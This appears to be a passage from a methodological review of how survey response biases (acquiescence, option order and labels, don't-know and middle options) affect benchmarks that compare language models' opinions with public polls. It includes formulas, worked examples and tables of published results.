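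The size of the effect also depends on who answers. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated part of the study. One question, for example, asked whether it was true that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and its other version asked whether it was true that he did not. The average gap between the two versions was 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 points among 2,193 people on the same online platform, and 4.9 points among 3,036 people in a higher-quality panel.

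Studies disagree about how education relates to acquiescence. Researchers have said since at least 1960 that less educated people acquiesce most, and Hill and Roberts at first agreed. But the survey company had entered the education level of 14 respondents as −3105, and once Hill and Roberts removed those values, the most educated respondents appeared to acquiesce most. In their replication, Cruz and colleagues found this reversed pattern again on the original platform but no relationship in the better panel. They attribute the reversed pattern to inattentive or dishonest respondents, some of whom probably claimed postgraduate degrees they did not have. Attention checks did not fully remove the pattern. Hill and Roberts also reported more acquiescence among younger and more ideological people. Those results held after the correction, but they deserve some caution because they come from the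 same platform.

### Item-specific questions

Many survey methodologists advise against the agree/disagree format altogether. They prefer item-specific questions, which use the possible answers as options and so give respondents no statement to agree with. For example, an item-specific question asks people to rate their health as excellent, very good, good, fair or bad, instead of asking how much they agree that their health is excellent.

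Saris and colleagues argue that the direct question is also easier to answer. Someone who hears "I am generally a happy person" has to work out that the researcher wants to know how often they are happy, decide how often that is, and then turn that into a degree of agreement. The last step can go wrong because a person might disagree if they are unhappy, if they are neither happy nor unhappy, if they are happy 55% of the time and don't count that as "generally", or if they are always happy and find "generally" too weak. "Strongly disagree" is also ambiguous, since it can express an extreme position or great certainty about a moderate one.

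Saris and colleagues tested the advice in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples in many countries. Respondents answered questions on the same subject in two formats, about an hour apart, and a statistical model split the variation in their answers into parts. Reliability is the share that is not random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from the opinion rather than the format. Multiplying the two gives what Saris and colleagues call quality, the share of all the variation that reflects the opinion. The table gives averages over 14 countries for the questions about doctors and 10 countries for those about work. The statements about doctors came in two versions, one with "rarely" and one with "usually", and the statements about work had answers from "not at all true" to "very true".

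| Subject | Quality, item-specific | Quality, statement |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors keep the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.20 (rarely), 0.48 (usually) |
| Doctors treat patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.18 (rarely), 0.40 (usually) |
| Doctors discuss treatment with patients first | 0.74 | 0.20 (rarely), 0.37 (usually) |
| Variety at work | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Job security | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Risk to health or safety at work | 0.80 | 0.60 |

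Acquiescence can explain only some of these differences. In the doctor experiment, the last two statements had low validity, between 0.37 and 0.68, as would be expected if people's answers depended partly on a habit of agreeing. Saris and colleagues note that other habits could produce the same result. In the work experiment, validity was close to 1 in every format, and the statements did worse because they produced more random error.

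The evidence on agree/disagree questions is mixed. The first doctor question did better as a statement with "usually", perhaps because patients do not know what doctors keep from them. In Belgium, the statements about work had a quality of around 0.9, compared with around 0.5 for the item-specific questions with four options. Earlier comparisons of the two formats also gave mixed results. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) argues that there is little evidence that item-specific options, which the American National Election Study had recently adopted, improve data quality. According to *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, the agree/disagree format can inflate endorsement, but the evidence is less clear on whether it harms criterion validity, which is how well a measure relates to the things it should relate to.

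Much of this dispute is irrelevant to opinion benchmarks, because they compare percentages, while quality and criterion validity depend on how answers vary from person to person. If acquiescence moved everyone up the scale by the same amount, the percentages would change but quality and criterion validity would not. A question can therefore rank respondents well and still give a misleading reference distribution.

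### "Yes" and "no" in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so Braun thought they might have picked up people's tendency to agree. He took 7,595 questions with two possible answers, phrased each in five ways (37,975 variations), and put them to GPT-4o and four smaller models with downloadable weights. The neutral phrasing named both options, as in "What kind of clause is this?" with "Valid" or "Void" as the answers. The other four were a plain yes/no question and questions beginning "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree". Tjuatja and colleagues had earlier found no consistent rise in agreement in their nine models, but they had used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and Braun points out that a "yes" to a negative question is ambiguous.

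In English, none of the five models became more agreeable. Answers equivalent to the second option were 31% to 203% more common with the plain yes/no phrasing than with the neutral one. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals disagreement or agreement (as in reply to "Do you disagree"). He found no clear pattern in German and Polish. The plain yes/no phrasing more than doubled one model's second-option answers in German and cut GPT-4o's by 24%.

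The table uses his English counts to show how often each model accepted option A, which the yes/no questions proposed. In the last column, accepting it means answering "no". Option A was correct for 49% of the questions.

| Model | Neutral: chose A | Plain: "yes" | "Do you agree": "yes" | "Do you disagree": "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
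| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

If the models favoured the word "no", the last column should be higher than the first, but it is lower for all five. Braun bases his conclusion on comparing these "no" answers with the B answers to the neutral question. Four of the models did answer "no" more often than B, but the two answers mean opposite things. The counts fit better with a shift away from whatever the question suggests, which looks like the reverse of acquiescence.

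Even that shift may come partly from the baseline. The neutral phrasing always listed option A first, and most of the models chose it far too often. Llama-3.1-8B classified 1,241 of 1,246 contract clauses as capping liability, when half of them did. With the plain yes/no phrasing, its accuracy on that task rose from 50% to 80%, so much of the increase in its "no" answers came from correcting earlier errors.

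Braun's texts all come from the legal domain, and every question has a right answer, although some of the tasks are closer to linguistics than to law. A model could lean one way when classifying contract clauses and another way when judging immigration policy. Braun also tested only one prompt for each phrasing.

Newer models still have such leanings, but the direction varies by model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on questions such as whether someone who is probably coming to a party might come. It measured bias as a model's accuracy when "yes" was correct minus its accuracy when "no" was correct, so a model that always says "yes" scores +1. Fourteen models leaned towards "no" and fifteen towards "yes". Even two models from the same company leaned in opposite directions, with Claude Opus 4.7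 at −0.25 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +0.10. The smallest Qwen 3 model reached +0.84. These scores are weak evidence of the size of the bias in opinion polls, because the questions were logic puzzles and Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could.

### Separating bias from content with reverse-keyed items

Opinion questions have no correct answers to measure bias against. Psychologists deal with this by including reverse-keyed items, statements worded so that agreeing indicates less of whatever the questionnaire measures. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary, forward-keyed item and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while a person with an agreement bias agrees with both.

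Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 models. They describe the answer $x$ of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, $b_i$ is the respondent's bias towards the high or low end of the scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Averaging over many items removes the noise and leaves a forward mean $F$ and a reverse mean $R$:

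$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

Adding the two equations eliminates the trait, and subtracting the second from the first eliminates the bias:

$$b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m, \qquad \theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2}$$

Suppose a model answers neuroticism items on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, and averages 3.8 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. The mean of the two averages is 3.6, so its agreement bias is 3.6 − 3 = 0.6. Half the difference between them is 0.2, so its neuroticism score corrected for that bias is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, barely above the midpoint. A researcher who used only the forward items would report 3.8 and call the model rather neurotic, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would reverse the score to 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 and call it rather calm.

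The same equations show whether respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias. A higher trait raises $F$ and lowers $R$, while a higher bias raises both. If trait and bias are independent, and noise is negligible, the correlation $\rho$ between the two means across respondents is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ are the variances of the bias and the trait. Rearranging gives the share of the variation that is due to bias, $(1 + \rho)/2$.

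Meyer and colleagues gave the models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also completed. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounts for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across all five personality traits, bias accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% between models. Five models answered every item with the same number. Excluding them lowers the models' correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, but bias still accounts for about 78% or more of the variation.

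Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so "acquiescence" is the wrong name for this bias and no single correction would suit all models. Among the 46 models with downloadable weights, larger ones were slightly less biased, but not significantly so. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, had about half the average bias of the others but were still less stable than people.

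A questionnaire without reverse-keyed items can hide agreement bias, because a model that always leans towards "agree" looks consistent when all the statements point the same way. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, in which between none and half of the items were reverse-keyed. Researchers commonly use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to judge whether the answers to a questionnaire's items are consistent with each other. On the measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally count as excellent. On the balanced measures, their answers were not consistent at all.

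Writing a good reverse-keyed item takes care, because the easiest method, inserting "not", can make the question harder for a model to answer correctly. Hasan and colleagues found that replacing "Is it incorrect that" with "Is it not correct that" lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 79% to 18%, although part of the drop may be because the second phrase sounds like a request for agreement. Negation does not seem to explain the personality results, which hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues limited the reverse-keyed items to those without negation.

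### From personality tests to poll questions

The 81–90% figure does not carry over directly to opinion benchmarks. It is the share of the differences between models that bias explains, not a share of any one model's answer or of its distance from the public. If every model had exactly the same trait, even a tiny bias would explain all the differences between them. Meyer and colleagues also tested only personality and risk. "I like to go to parties" is an odd statement to put to a model, and training may have given models firmer positions on abortion or gun laws than on parties. The models they tested gave a single answer to each item, whereas a benchmark compares distributions of answers.

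Agreement bias is harder to separate from the trait being measured in a poll than in a personality test, because the poll has only one version of each question. An average answer of 3.8 could come from a trait of 3.8 and no bias, or from a trait of 3.2 and a bias of 0.6. A researcher also cannot measure a model's bias on a personality test and subtract it from the poll results, because Meyer and colleagues found that the bias was less stable across different kinds of instruments than within one.

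Response bias can lower an alignment score even when a model and the public have the same opinions. Suppose that both would split 50/50 on a statement if its form had no influence, but acquiescence moves 10 points of the public's answers to "agree" and the model's bias moves 10 points of its answers to "disagree". The benchmark then compares 60% agreement with 40%, which lowers the OpinionQA score from 1.00 to 0.80 and the GlobalOpinionQA score from 1.00 to 0.83 (with base-2 logarithms). With a smaller human effect, like the 4.9-point gap between versions in the better panel of Cruz and colleagues, about 52.5% of the public would agree and the OpinionQA score would be about 0.88.

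Adding the opposite statement to the benchmark would not by itself solve the problem, because the public would again agree at 60% and the model at 40%, for another score of 0.80. The errors cancel only if the researcher combines the answers to the two statements before scoring. Public support for the policy is then the average of 60% and 40%, and the model's is the average of 40% and 60%. Both are 50%, so the score returns to 1.00.

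Comparisons between groups are also distorted if some groups acquiesce more than others. If two groups' opinions are both split 50/50, but acquiescence raises one group's measured agreement to 60%, a model that answers "agree" 40% of the time scores 0.80 with that group and 0.90 with the other, although the groups differ only in how readily they say "agree".

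## Order and labels of the answer options

A poll question with a list of answers has to present them in some order, and a prompt usually also labels each one with a letter or number. The order usually affects people's answers slightly, but in many language models of the early 2020s, the order and letters influenced the answers more than the content of the question did.

### Order effects in people

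A response-order effect is a change in answers caused by the order of the options. It is called primacy when it favours early options and recency when it favours late ones. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) summarizes earlier research on human respondents, which found primacy in surveys that people read and recency in surveys that they hear.

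In 1987, Krosnick and Alwin used the theory of satisficing to explain why readers tend to choose early options and listeners late ones. Readers who satisfice start at the top of the list, so they settle on an early option that seems good enough. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, listeners have little time to consider each early option before hearing the next, and they remember the last ones best.

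*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) describes order effects in people as generally modest, citing Krosnick and Alwin and a 2007 study of spoken questions by Holbrook and colleagues. The evidence on rating scales, such as "never" to "always", is mixed. Some experiments find that reversing the scale does not change answers. When it does, people usually choose the points near the start more often.

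Order can also affect how many people give an opinion. In NORC's experiment on sexual orientation, fewer people chose "I don't know the answer" when the list began with "Straight, that is, not gay or lesbian".

### The orders that respondents saw

Pollsters can't remove an order effect, but they can keep it from always favouring the same option. Pew Research Center randomizes many lists that have no natural order, such as issues that might decide someone's vote. It generally keeps a scale like "excellent" to "poor" in order, because the order helps people find their place on it, but it reverses some scales for half the sample. On abortion, half the sample gets a scale that starts with "legal in all cases" and the other half gets the reverse, starting with "illegal in all cases". To make such splits, Pew Research Center (2026) randomly assigned each panelist in its February survey on artificial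 intelligence to Form 1 or Form 2.

OpinionQA shows a model each question once, with the options in the survey designers' order. The reference distribution may therefore average over orders that the model is never shown. Suppose the public is evenly split between two options and primacy adds 4 points to whichever comes first. If Pew reverses the options for half the sample, the pooled result is 50% for each. A model with the same opinions and the same primacy effect is shown only one order and gives the first option 54%. It scores 0.96 instead of 1 because the order effect was averaged out of the public's answers but not the model's.

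A researcher could present the options to the model in several orders too, but which orders to use depends on the question. Four options have 24 possible orders. If Pew randomized the list, respondents as a group saw all 24, but if the options formed an ordered scale, they saw only one or two.

### Letters and positions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, conducted the most extensive study of these effects in the models of that period. They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, to 43 models, ranging from one with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to GPT-4. They used the same prompt as OpinionQA and calculated the answer shares in the same way.

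The questions ask for facts about a person, such as sex, health insurance and whether the person has given birth in the past year. About 3.2 million people's answers serve as the reference. The questions make a good test because people's answers are spread so differently: nearly half and half on sex, and overwhelmingly "no" on giving birth. To measure the spread, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use normalized entropy,

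$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the share of option $i$. It is 1 when all options have equal shares and 0 when one option has everything. A 95/5 split has an entropy of 0.29.

The entropy of a given model's answers, meaning their spread across the options, hardly varied between questions, including those on sex, insurance and giving birth. Larger models had higher entropy than smaller ones on every question. This suggested that something other than the questions was determining the answers.

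To find out what it was, the researchers moved the answers around while leaving the letters in alphabetical order, so that "male" was sometimes A and sometimes B. They ran every possible order for questions with up to six options, at most 5,000 orders for longer lists, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query. They then calculated each model's A-bias on each question:

$$\text{A-bias} = \bar{P}(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

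Here $\bar{P}(\text{A})$ is the average probability that the model gives to the letter A across the orders. If a model responds only to content, this average is $1/k$ because each answer appears at A equally often, so the A-bias is zero. A model that always picks A has an A-bias of 0.5 on a question with two options and 0.75 on one with four.

All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which gave nearly all their probability to one letter. Models trained to follow instructions or trained on human feedback were about as biased as base models, which have only learned to continue text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few, depending on which sex was listed first.

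In this test, A was always the first letter on the list, so a preference for A could also have been a preference for the first position. The researchers separated the two in several families of base models by shuffling the letters as well, producing lists such as "B. Male, A. Female". They collected 3,000 sets of probabilities per question and tested whether the choices favoured some letters or positions over others. Both biases were statistically significant on most questions, though with so many trials even a small bias can be significant. Letter bias was more widespread, and position bias declined more with model size.

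Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models favoured "A" because so many English sentences begin with that word. They tested this by replacing the label "B" with "I", which begins even more sentences, and the small models came to prefer "I". They then tried letters with more similar frequencies, such as R, S, N and L. Somewhat fewer questions showed label bias, but the models relied more on the options' position.

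Human primacy has a different explanation, which depends on the order in which people read the options and does not predict a preference for the letter A.

### Averaging over all orders

Survey researchers randomize the order of answer options to spread order effects evenly, and the same can be done with a model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "adjusted response" for a model's opinion distribution averaged over different orders of the options, with each probability assigned to the answer rather than its letter.

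Suppose that 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the public choose the first, second, third and fourth of four ordered options. A model has the same opinions, but it puts 20% of its probability on the letter A whatever A stands for, and divides the other 80% according to the options' content. In the original order, the first option is A, so it gets 32% (80% of 40%) plus the extra 20%, or 52% in total. The table gives the results with OpinionQA's formula.

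| Order of the options | Model's answers, matched to the original options | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52 / 24 / 16 / 8 | 0.93 |
| Reversed | 32 / 24 / 16 / 28 | 0.87 |
| Average of original and reversed | 42 / 24 / 16 / 18 | 0.95 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 37 / 29 / 21 / 13 | 0.97 |

Averaging over all the orders gives the best score, but it doesn't recover the 40/30/20/10. It divides the 20% equally among the four options, so each gets 5 points. If $\lambda$ is the share of probability that goes to A and $c_i$ is the share that option $i$ would get from content alone, the adjusted share is

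$$\bar{p}_i = (1-\lambda)\,c_i + \frac{\lambda}{k}$$

The second term pulls every share towards $1/k$, so label bias flattens the adjusted response when the option order is randomized. A model that always answers A, for example, has an adjusted response of exactly 25% on each of four options. Its normalized entropy is 1, the same as for a model that is equally likely to choose each option based on its content. An even adjusted response can therefore occur either because the model's content preferences are balanced or because content has no effect on its answers.

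If this simple description of the bias is right, a researcher can undo the flattening. The A-bias equals $\lambda(1-1/k)$, so the example's A-bias of 0.15 gives $\lambda = 0.15/0.75 = 0.2$. Subtracting $\lambda/k$, or 5 points, from the first option's 37% and dividing by $1-\lambda$, or 0.8, recovers the original 40%. This works only if the same share goes to A in every order. A model might instead follow the letter mainly when it has no strong preference among the answers, and then the correction would be wrong. The correction can't be applied to a model that always answers A, because that model's answers don't depend on the options' content and the formula would divide by zero.

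Adjustment made the base models' answers nearly uniform on every census question. The differences between small and large models disappeared, which confirmed that these differences had come mostly from label and order biases. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers generally remained more evenly spread than the census responses. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its adjusted answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

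That last figure depends on both the prompt and the measure. The prompt asks about "this person" without describing anyone, so a model can rely only on how common each answer is in the population. The measure is the KL divergence from the model to the census. If 5% of people give one of two answers and a model puts 25% on it, the model is 20 points from the census and 25 points from an even split. But its KL divergence is 0.32 from the census and 0.19 from the even split (with base-2 logarithms), because KL divergence rises sharply when a model puts too much probability on answers that people rarely give. With a different measure, GPT-4's count could have been higher than six questions.

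The wider result holds despite both objections. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis with the opinion questions and scoring formulas of OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Every model they tested gave answers closer to uniform than to those of any demographic group or country. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost, so these results don't show how GPT-4 would have done on the opinion questions.

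They also had models fill in whole census questionnaires, one answer after another, and trained a classifier to tell the models' responses from real ones. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model, whether or not the options were randomized. Randomizing therefore removed the advantage of particular letters but didn't make the answers resemble those of a population.

### Why evenly divided groups score highest

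A model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will appear to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose one group answers a four-option question 30/30/20/20 and another answers it 60/20/10/10. A model that puts 25% on each option shows no preference, yet it scores 0.93 with the first group and 0.73 with the second.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the higher the entropy of a group's answers, the better the models appeared to represent it. This held across the 50 US states and in the opinion surveys, with and without adjustment, although adjustment changed the models' ranking. In the opinion surveys, three chat models were exceptions before adjustment: Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, which had used the most computing power in pre-training.

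This offers another explanation for some of OpinionQA's findings, one that requires no special feature of the training data. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, held moderate views or were Protestant or Catholic, and that all the models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In Pew's data, the groups most aligned with base models have the most evenly spread answers within their categories of income, ideology and religion. Widowed people and those over 65 have the least evenly spread answers within marital status and age.

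Label bias makes the problem worse even for a model that has opinions. In the worked example, the adjusted model scores 0.97 with the public whose opinions it shares. It would score 0.98 with another group that answered 35/28/22/15, only because that group's answers are more evenly spread.

The correlation doesn't prove that every difference between groups is an artifact. Evenness cannot explain the results of a model that puts almost all its probability on one answer, as text-davinci-003 often did. Such a model should be furthest from divided groups and closest to groups that mostly choose the same answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after training on human feedback could also be an artifact, but they did not repeat their opinion-survey analysis on the OpenAI models that showed this shift.

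### OpinionQA's permutation check

Santurkar and colleagues tested the effect of order. They shuffled each question's options once, gave all nine models the same order, and recalculated the scores. They report that scores fell slightly for all models, but that the ranking of models and the groups they resemble stayed largely the same. They attribute part of the drop to the human answers, which came from people who saw the options in their natural order.

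The detailed results are less uniform. In the comparison with people in the Northeast, text-davinci-002's score fell from 0.764 to 0.713 and text-davinci-003's from 0.704 to 0.686, while the score of davinci, a base model, rose from 0.788 to 0.799. The drop of 0.051 for text-davinci-002 is as large as the difference between text-davinci-003's scores with very liberal and very conservative people. In the broadest comparison, base models still scored well above the OpenAI models trained on human feedback.

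The ranking of groups was stable for some models but not for others. The table shows how closely two of OpenAI's models matched six of the religious groups.

| Group | text-davinci-002, original order | text-davinci-002, random order | text-davinci-003, original order | text-davinci-003, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 0.770 | 0.722 | 0.716 | 0.706 |
| Atheist | 0.765 | 0.720 | 0.713 | 0.705 |
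| Nothing in particular | 0.765 | 0.707 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Protestant | 0.755 | 0.702 | 0.694 | 0.675 |
| Muslim | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.685 |
| Hindu | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.686 |

Hindus had the lowest match with text-davinci-002 of all twelve religious groups when the options were in the original order, but tied with agnostics for the highest when the order was random. For text-davinci-003, agnostics and atheists ranked highest in both orders. The order of the options could therefore change which religious group one model seems to represent best, but not change the result for another model from the same company.

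A small change in the average score is also weak evidence that label bias is small. In the worked example, the model scores 0.93, 0.95, 0.92 or 0.87, depending on whether the first, second, third or fourth option gets the letter A. With one random order per question, the average over many such questions would be about 0.92, only 0.01 lower than in the original order, even though a fifth of the model's probability doesn't depend on the content of the answers. The drop is small because orders that raise the score partly offset those that lower it.

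The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after scoring. Averaging the model's answers over all the orders and then scoring the result gives 0.97, while scoring each order separately and averaging the scores gives 0.92. Papers that report randomizing the options need to state which method they used.

### Later models

Rupprecht and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models, including Gemini-1.5-Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each question 25 times with the answer options in their original order and 25 times with the order reversed. All nine models chose the original first option more often when it came last. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027% (for Llama-3.1-8B), although a percentage that large can occur when a model rarely chose the option in the original order.

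This looks like recency, the opposite of a preference for the first option. Rupprecht and colleagues compare it to how people behave in spoken surveys, but the models received the options in writing, where people would be expected to favour the first options. The options were also numbered instead of lettered, and it is unclear whether the numbers moved with them. According to the paper's description, the numbers stayed in place, so the option that moved to the end got a new number, but in the printed example each option keeps its number. Only the second procedure would separate the effect of position from that of the label. In the example, the reversal also moved "Don't know" from the end of the list to the beginning.

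Larger models were generally more stable. After the reversal, Gemini-1.5-Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of the questions and Llama-3.3-70B on 50%, while Llama-3.2-1B did so on none. But size was not the only factor, since the much smaller Mistral-7B reached 68%. Some of the small models' instability may also be ordinary randomness, because exact agreement is hard to reach when a model's answers vary. If a model chooses between two options at random with equal probability, two sets of 25 answers will have the same distribution only about one time in nine, even if the order has no effect.

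Williams and colleagues found that option order had a large effect on one small model, Phi-3-mini. They had it answer 193 World Values Survey questions as a member of various groups, and reversed the options in half of the 500 samples per question. When all the answers were put on a common scale from 0 to 1, the average was about 0.47 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed one, so the model favoured options near the end of the list. For versions of the model trained on posts from different groups of Reddit users, the average shifted by 0.13 to 0.30.

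With a shift of 0.2, a model that matched the public perfectly in one order would score at most about 0.80 in the other. Williams and colleagues reduced the problem by combining the two halves, but here too, combining them flattens the answers. If 21% of the probability always goes to the last option, the average based on content alone is 0.26/0.79, or about 0.33, but combining the halves gives 0.37, which is closer to the middle of the scale. The prompt may have contributed to the effect, because its only example answer was number 4, the last of the four options in the sample question, and a small model could have imitated it.

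The labels also still affect models' answers. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on factual and opinion questions. They measured consistency as the share of a question's variants that produced its most common answer. When they replaced the letters with numbers, Roman numerals or symbols, consistency was 0.83 on factual questions and 0.77 on opinion questions. Rewording the instruction had a smaller effect, with consistency of 0.94 on factual questions and 0.89 on opinion questions.

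Changing the order of the options appeared to reduce consistency far more, to 0.49 on factual questions and 0.33 on opinion questions. These figures may be misleading, because Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched substituted labels to the original answers, but it isn't clear that they did the same for shuffled opinion items. If they compared letters instead of answers, a model that chose the same answer in four orders, each time under a different letter, would score only 0.25 despite being perfectly consistent, and a model that always chose A would score 1.

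*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested models on questions from GlobalOpinionQA and found that the direction of the scale and other features of the format often changed the models' answers by more than people's answers differ between cultures. The country that seems closest to a model when the scale ascends may therefore not be the closest when it descends.

The near-uniform answers of 2023 may not describe newer models. They were most typical of base models, and the public mostly uses models with further training. The newest model in the experiments by Rupprecht, Williams and their colleagues is Llama-3.3-70B, from December 2024, so those experiments can't show how large the order effects are in the leading models of late 2026. The direction of the effect also varies, since some models favour A and others the end of the list. Averaging over orders still flattens the answers of any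 model that gives part of its probability to a label or position, but it changes nothing for a model without such a bias.

Checking a new model for order and label effects takes little work because *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to language models, can automatically reverse or randomize the options and replace their labels. When Pew reversed an ordered scale for half its sample, running the model in both orders reproduces what respondents saw. In the worked example, this would give a score of 0.95, and the remaining 0.05 would still come from label bias.

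## Don't-know, middle and refusal options

Someone answering a poll can avoid taking a side by saying "don't know", choosing a middle option, replying that it depends, or leaving the question blank. Survey researchers call "don't know", "no opinion", refusals and skipped questions non-substantive answers. How many people give these answers depends heavily on whether the question offers them, and opinion benchmarks often give a model different options for avoiding a side than the public had.

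### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers would have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded that some people had a stable opinion on the question and the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes.

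Christopher Achen disagreed in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He argued that vague questions caused most of the instability, and that people's attitudes looked quite stable after a correction for this.

Bishop and colleagues tested for invented opinions more directly in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980). They asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Schuman and Presser found something similar with real but obscure bills. They thought people were guessing from a bill's name what it would do, then giving a sincere opinion of their guess.

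OpinionQA rescales the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to 100%, so it would produce an opinion distribution on the Public Affairs Act for any model. The distribution alone can't show whether the model has a consistent tendency on the subject.

### The "no opinion" filter

A filter is question wording that offers respondents a no-opinion option, such as "or do you not have an opinion on that?" In their 1981 book, Schuman and Presser report a split-ballot experiment using a question about whether Russian leaders were trying to get along with America. Without a filter, about 50% agreed, 35% disagreed and 15% said they didn't know. With a filter, about 39% agreed, 23% disagreed and 38% had no opinion.

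Filters are meant to screen out non-attitudes. Bishop and colleagues found that far fewer people gave an opinion on the fictitious act when the question included a filter.

The argument against offering a no-opinion option is that people who do have opinions may choose it to avoid the work of reporting them. Krosnick and colleagues examined nine experiments from three household surveys in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). People chose the option more often when they were less educated, when they put little effort into answering, and when the question came late in the interview. These patterns suggest satisficing, although less educated people may also have fewer opinions on public affairs. The study also found that leaving out the option did not make the data worse, which is harder to reconcile with the case for offering it. If the option removed mostly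 random answers, the remaining answers should have been more consistent over time.

The effect of a filter on a benchmark score depends on how the people who give an opinion only without one divide between the two sides. Suppose a public answers 36% in favour, 24% against and 40% "don't know" with a filter, and 50%, 45% and 5% without one. Leaving out "don't know" turns these into 60/40 and 53/47. Under OpinionQA's formula, a model at 60/40 scores 1.00 against the first result and 0.93 against the second. The score falls because the extra 35% who answer without a filter lean the other way, with 14 points in favour and 21 against. If they had divided 60/40 like everyone else, the score would have stayed at 1.00.

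A benchmark can also keep "don't know" as an option when it calculates the score. The table gives the results for the same model, which never answers "don't know".

| Treatment of "don't know" | Poll with filter | Poll without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped, OpinionQA formula | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Dropped, GlobalOpinionQA formula (base 2) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Kept as an option, GlobalOpinionQA formula (base 2) | 0.51 | 0.83 |

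The model matches the filtered poll better if the benchmark drops "don't know", and the unfiltered poll better if it keeps it.

In most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, a filter had little effect on the balance between the two sides among people who gave an opinion. On the question about Russian leaders, about 59% of those with an opinion agreed without the filter and 63% agreed with it, a difference of 0.04 in the OpinionQA score. The difference in the invented example is therefore fairly large.

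A don't-know filter may not change a model's answers the way it changes people's. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on changes of question format, including an added "don't know" option, and none matched people's reactions to all of them.

### Middle options

Offering a middle option has a similar effect on people. Schuman and Presser found that an explicit choice such as "about the same as now" usually raised the share giving that answer by 10 to 20 points, again with little change in the balance between the sides. A middle answer can mean either a moderate view or no opinion. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (2014), Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked people who had chosen "neither/nor" what they meant by it, and found that most had no opinion and had chosen the middle to avoid admitting it.

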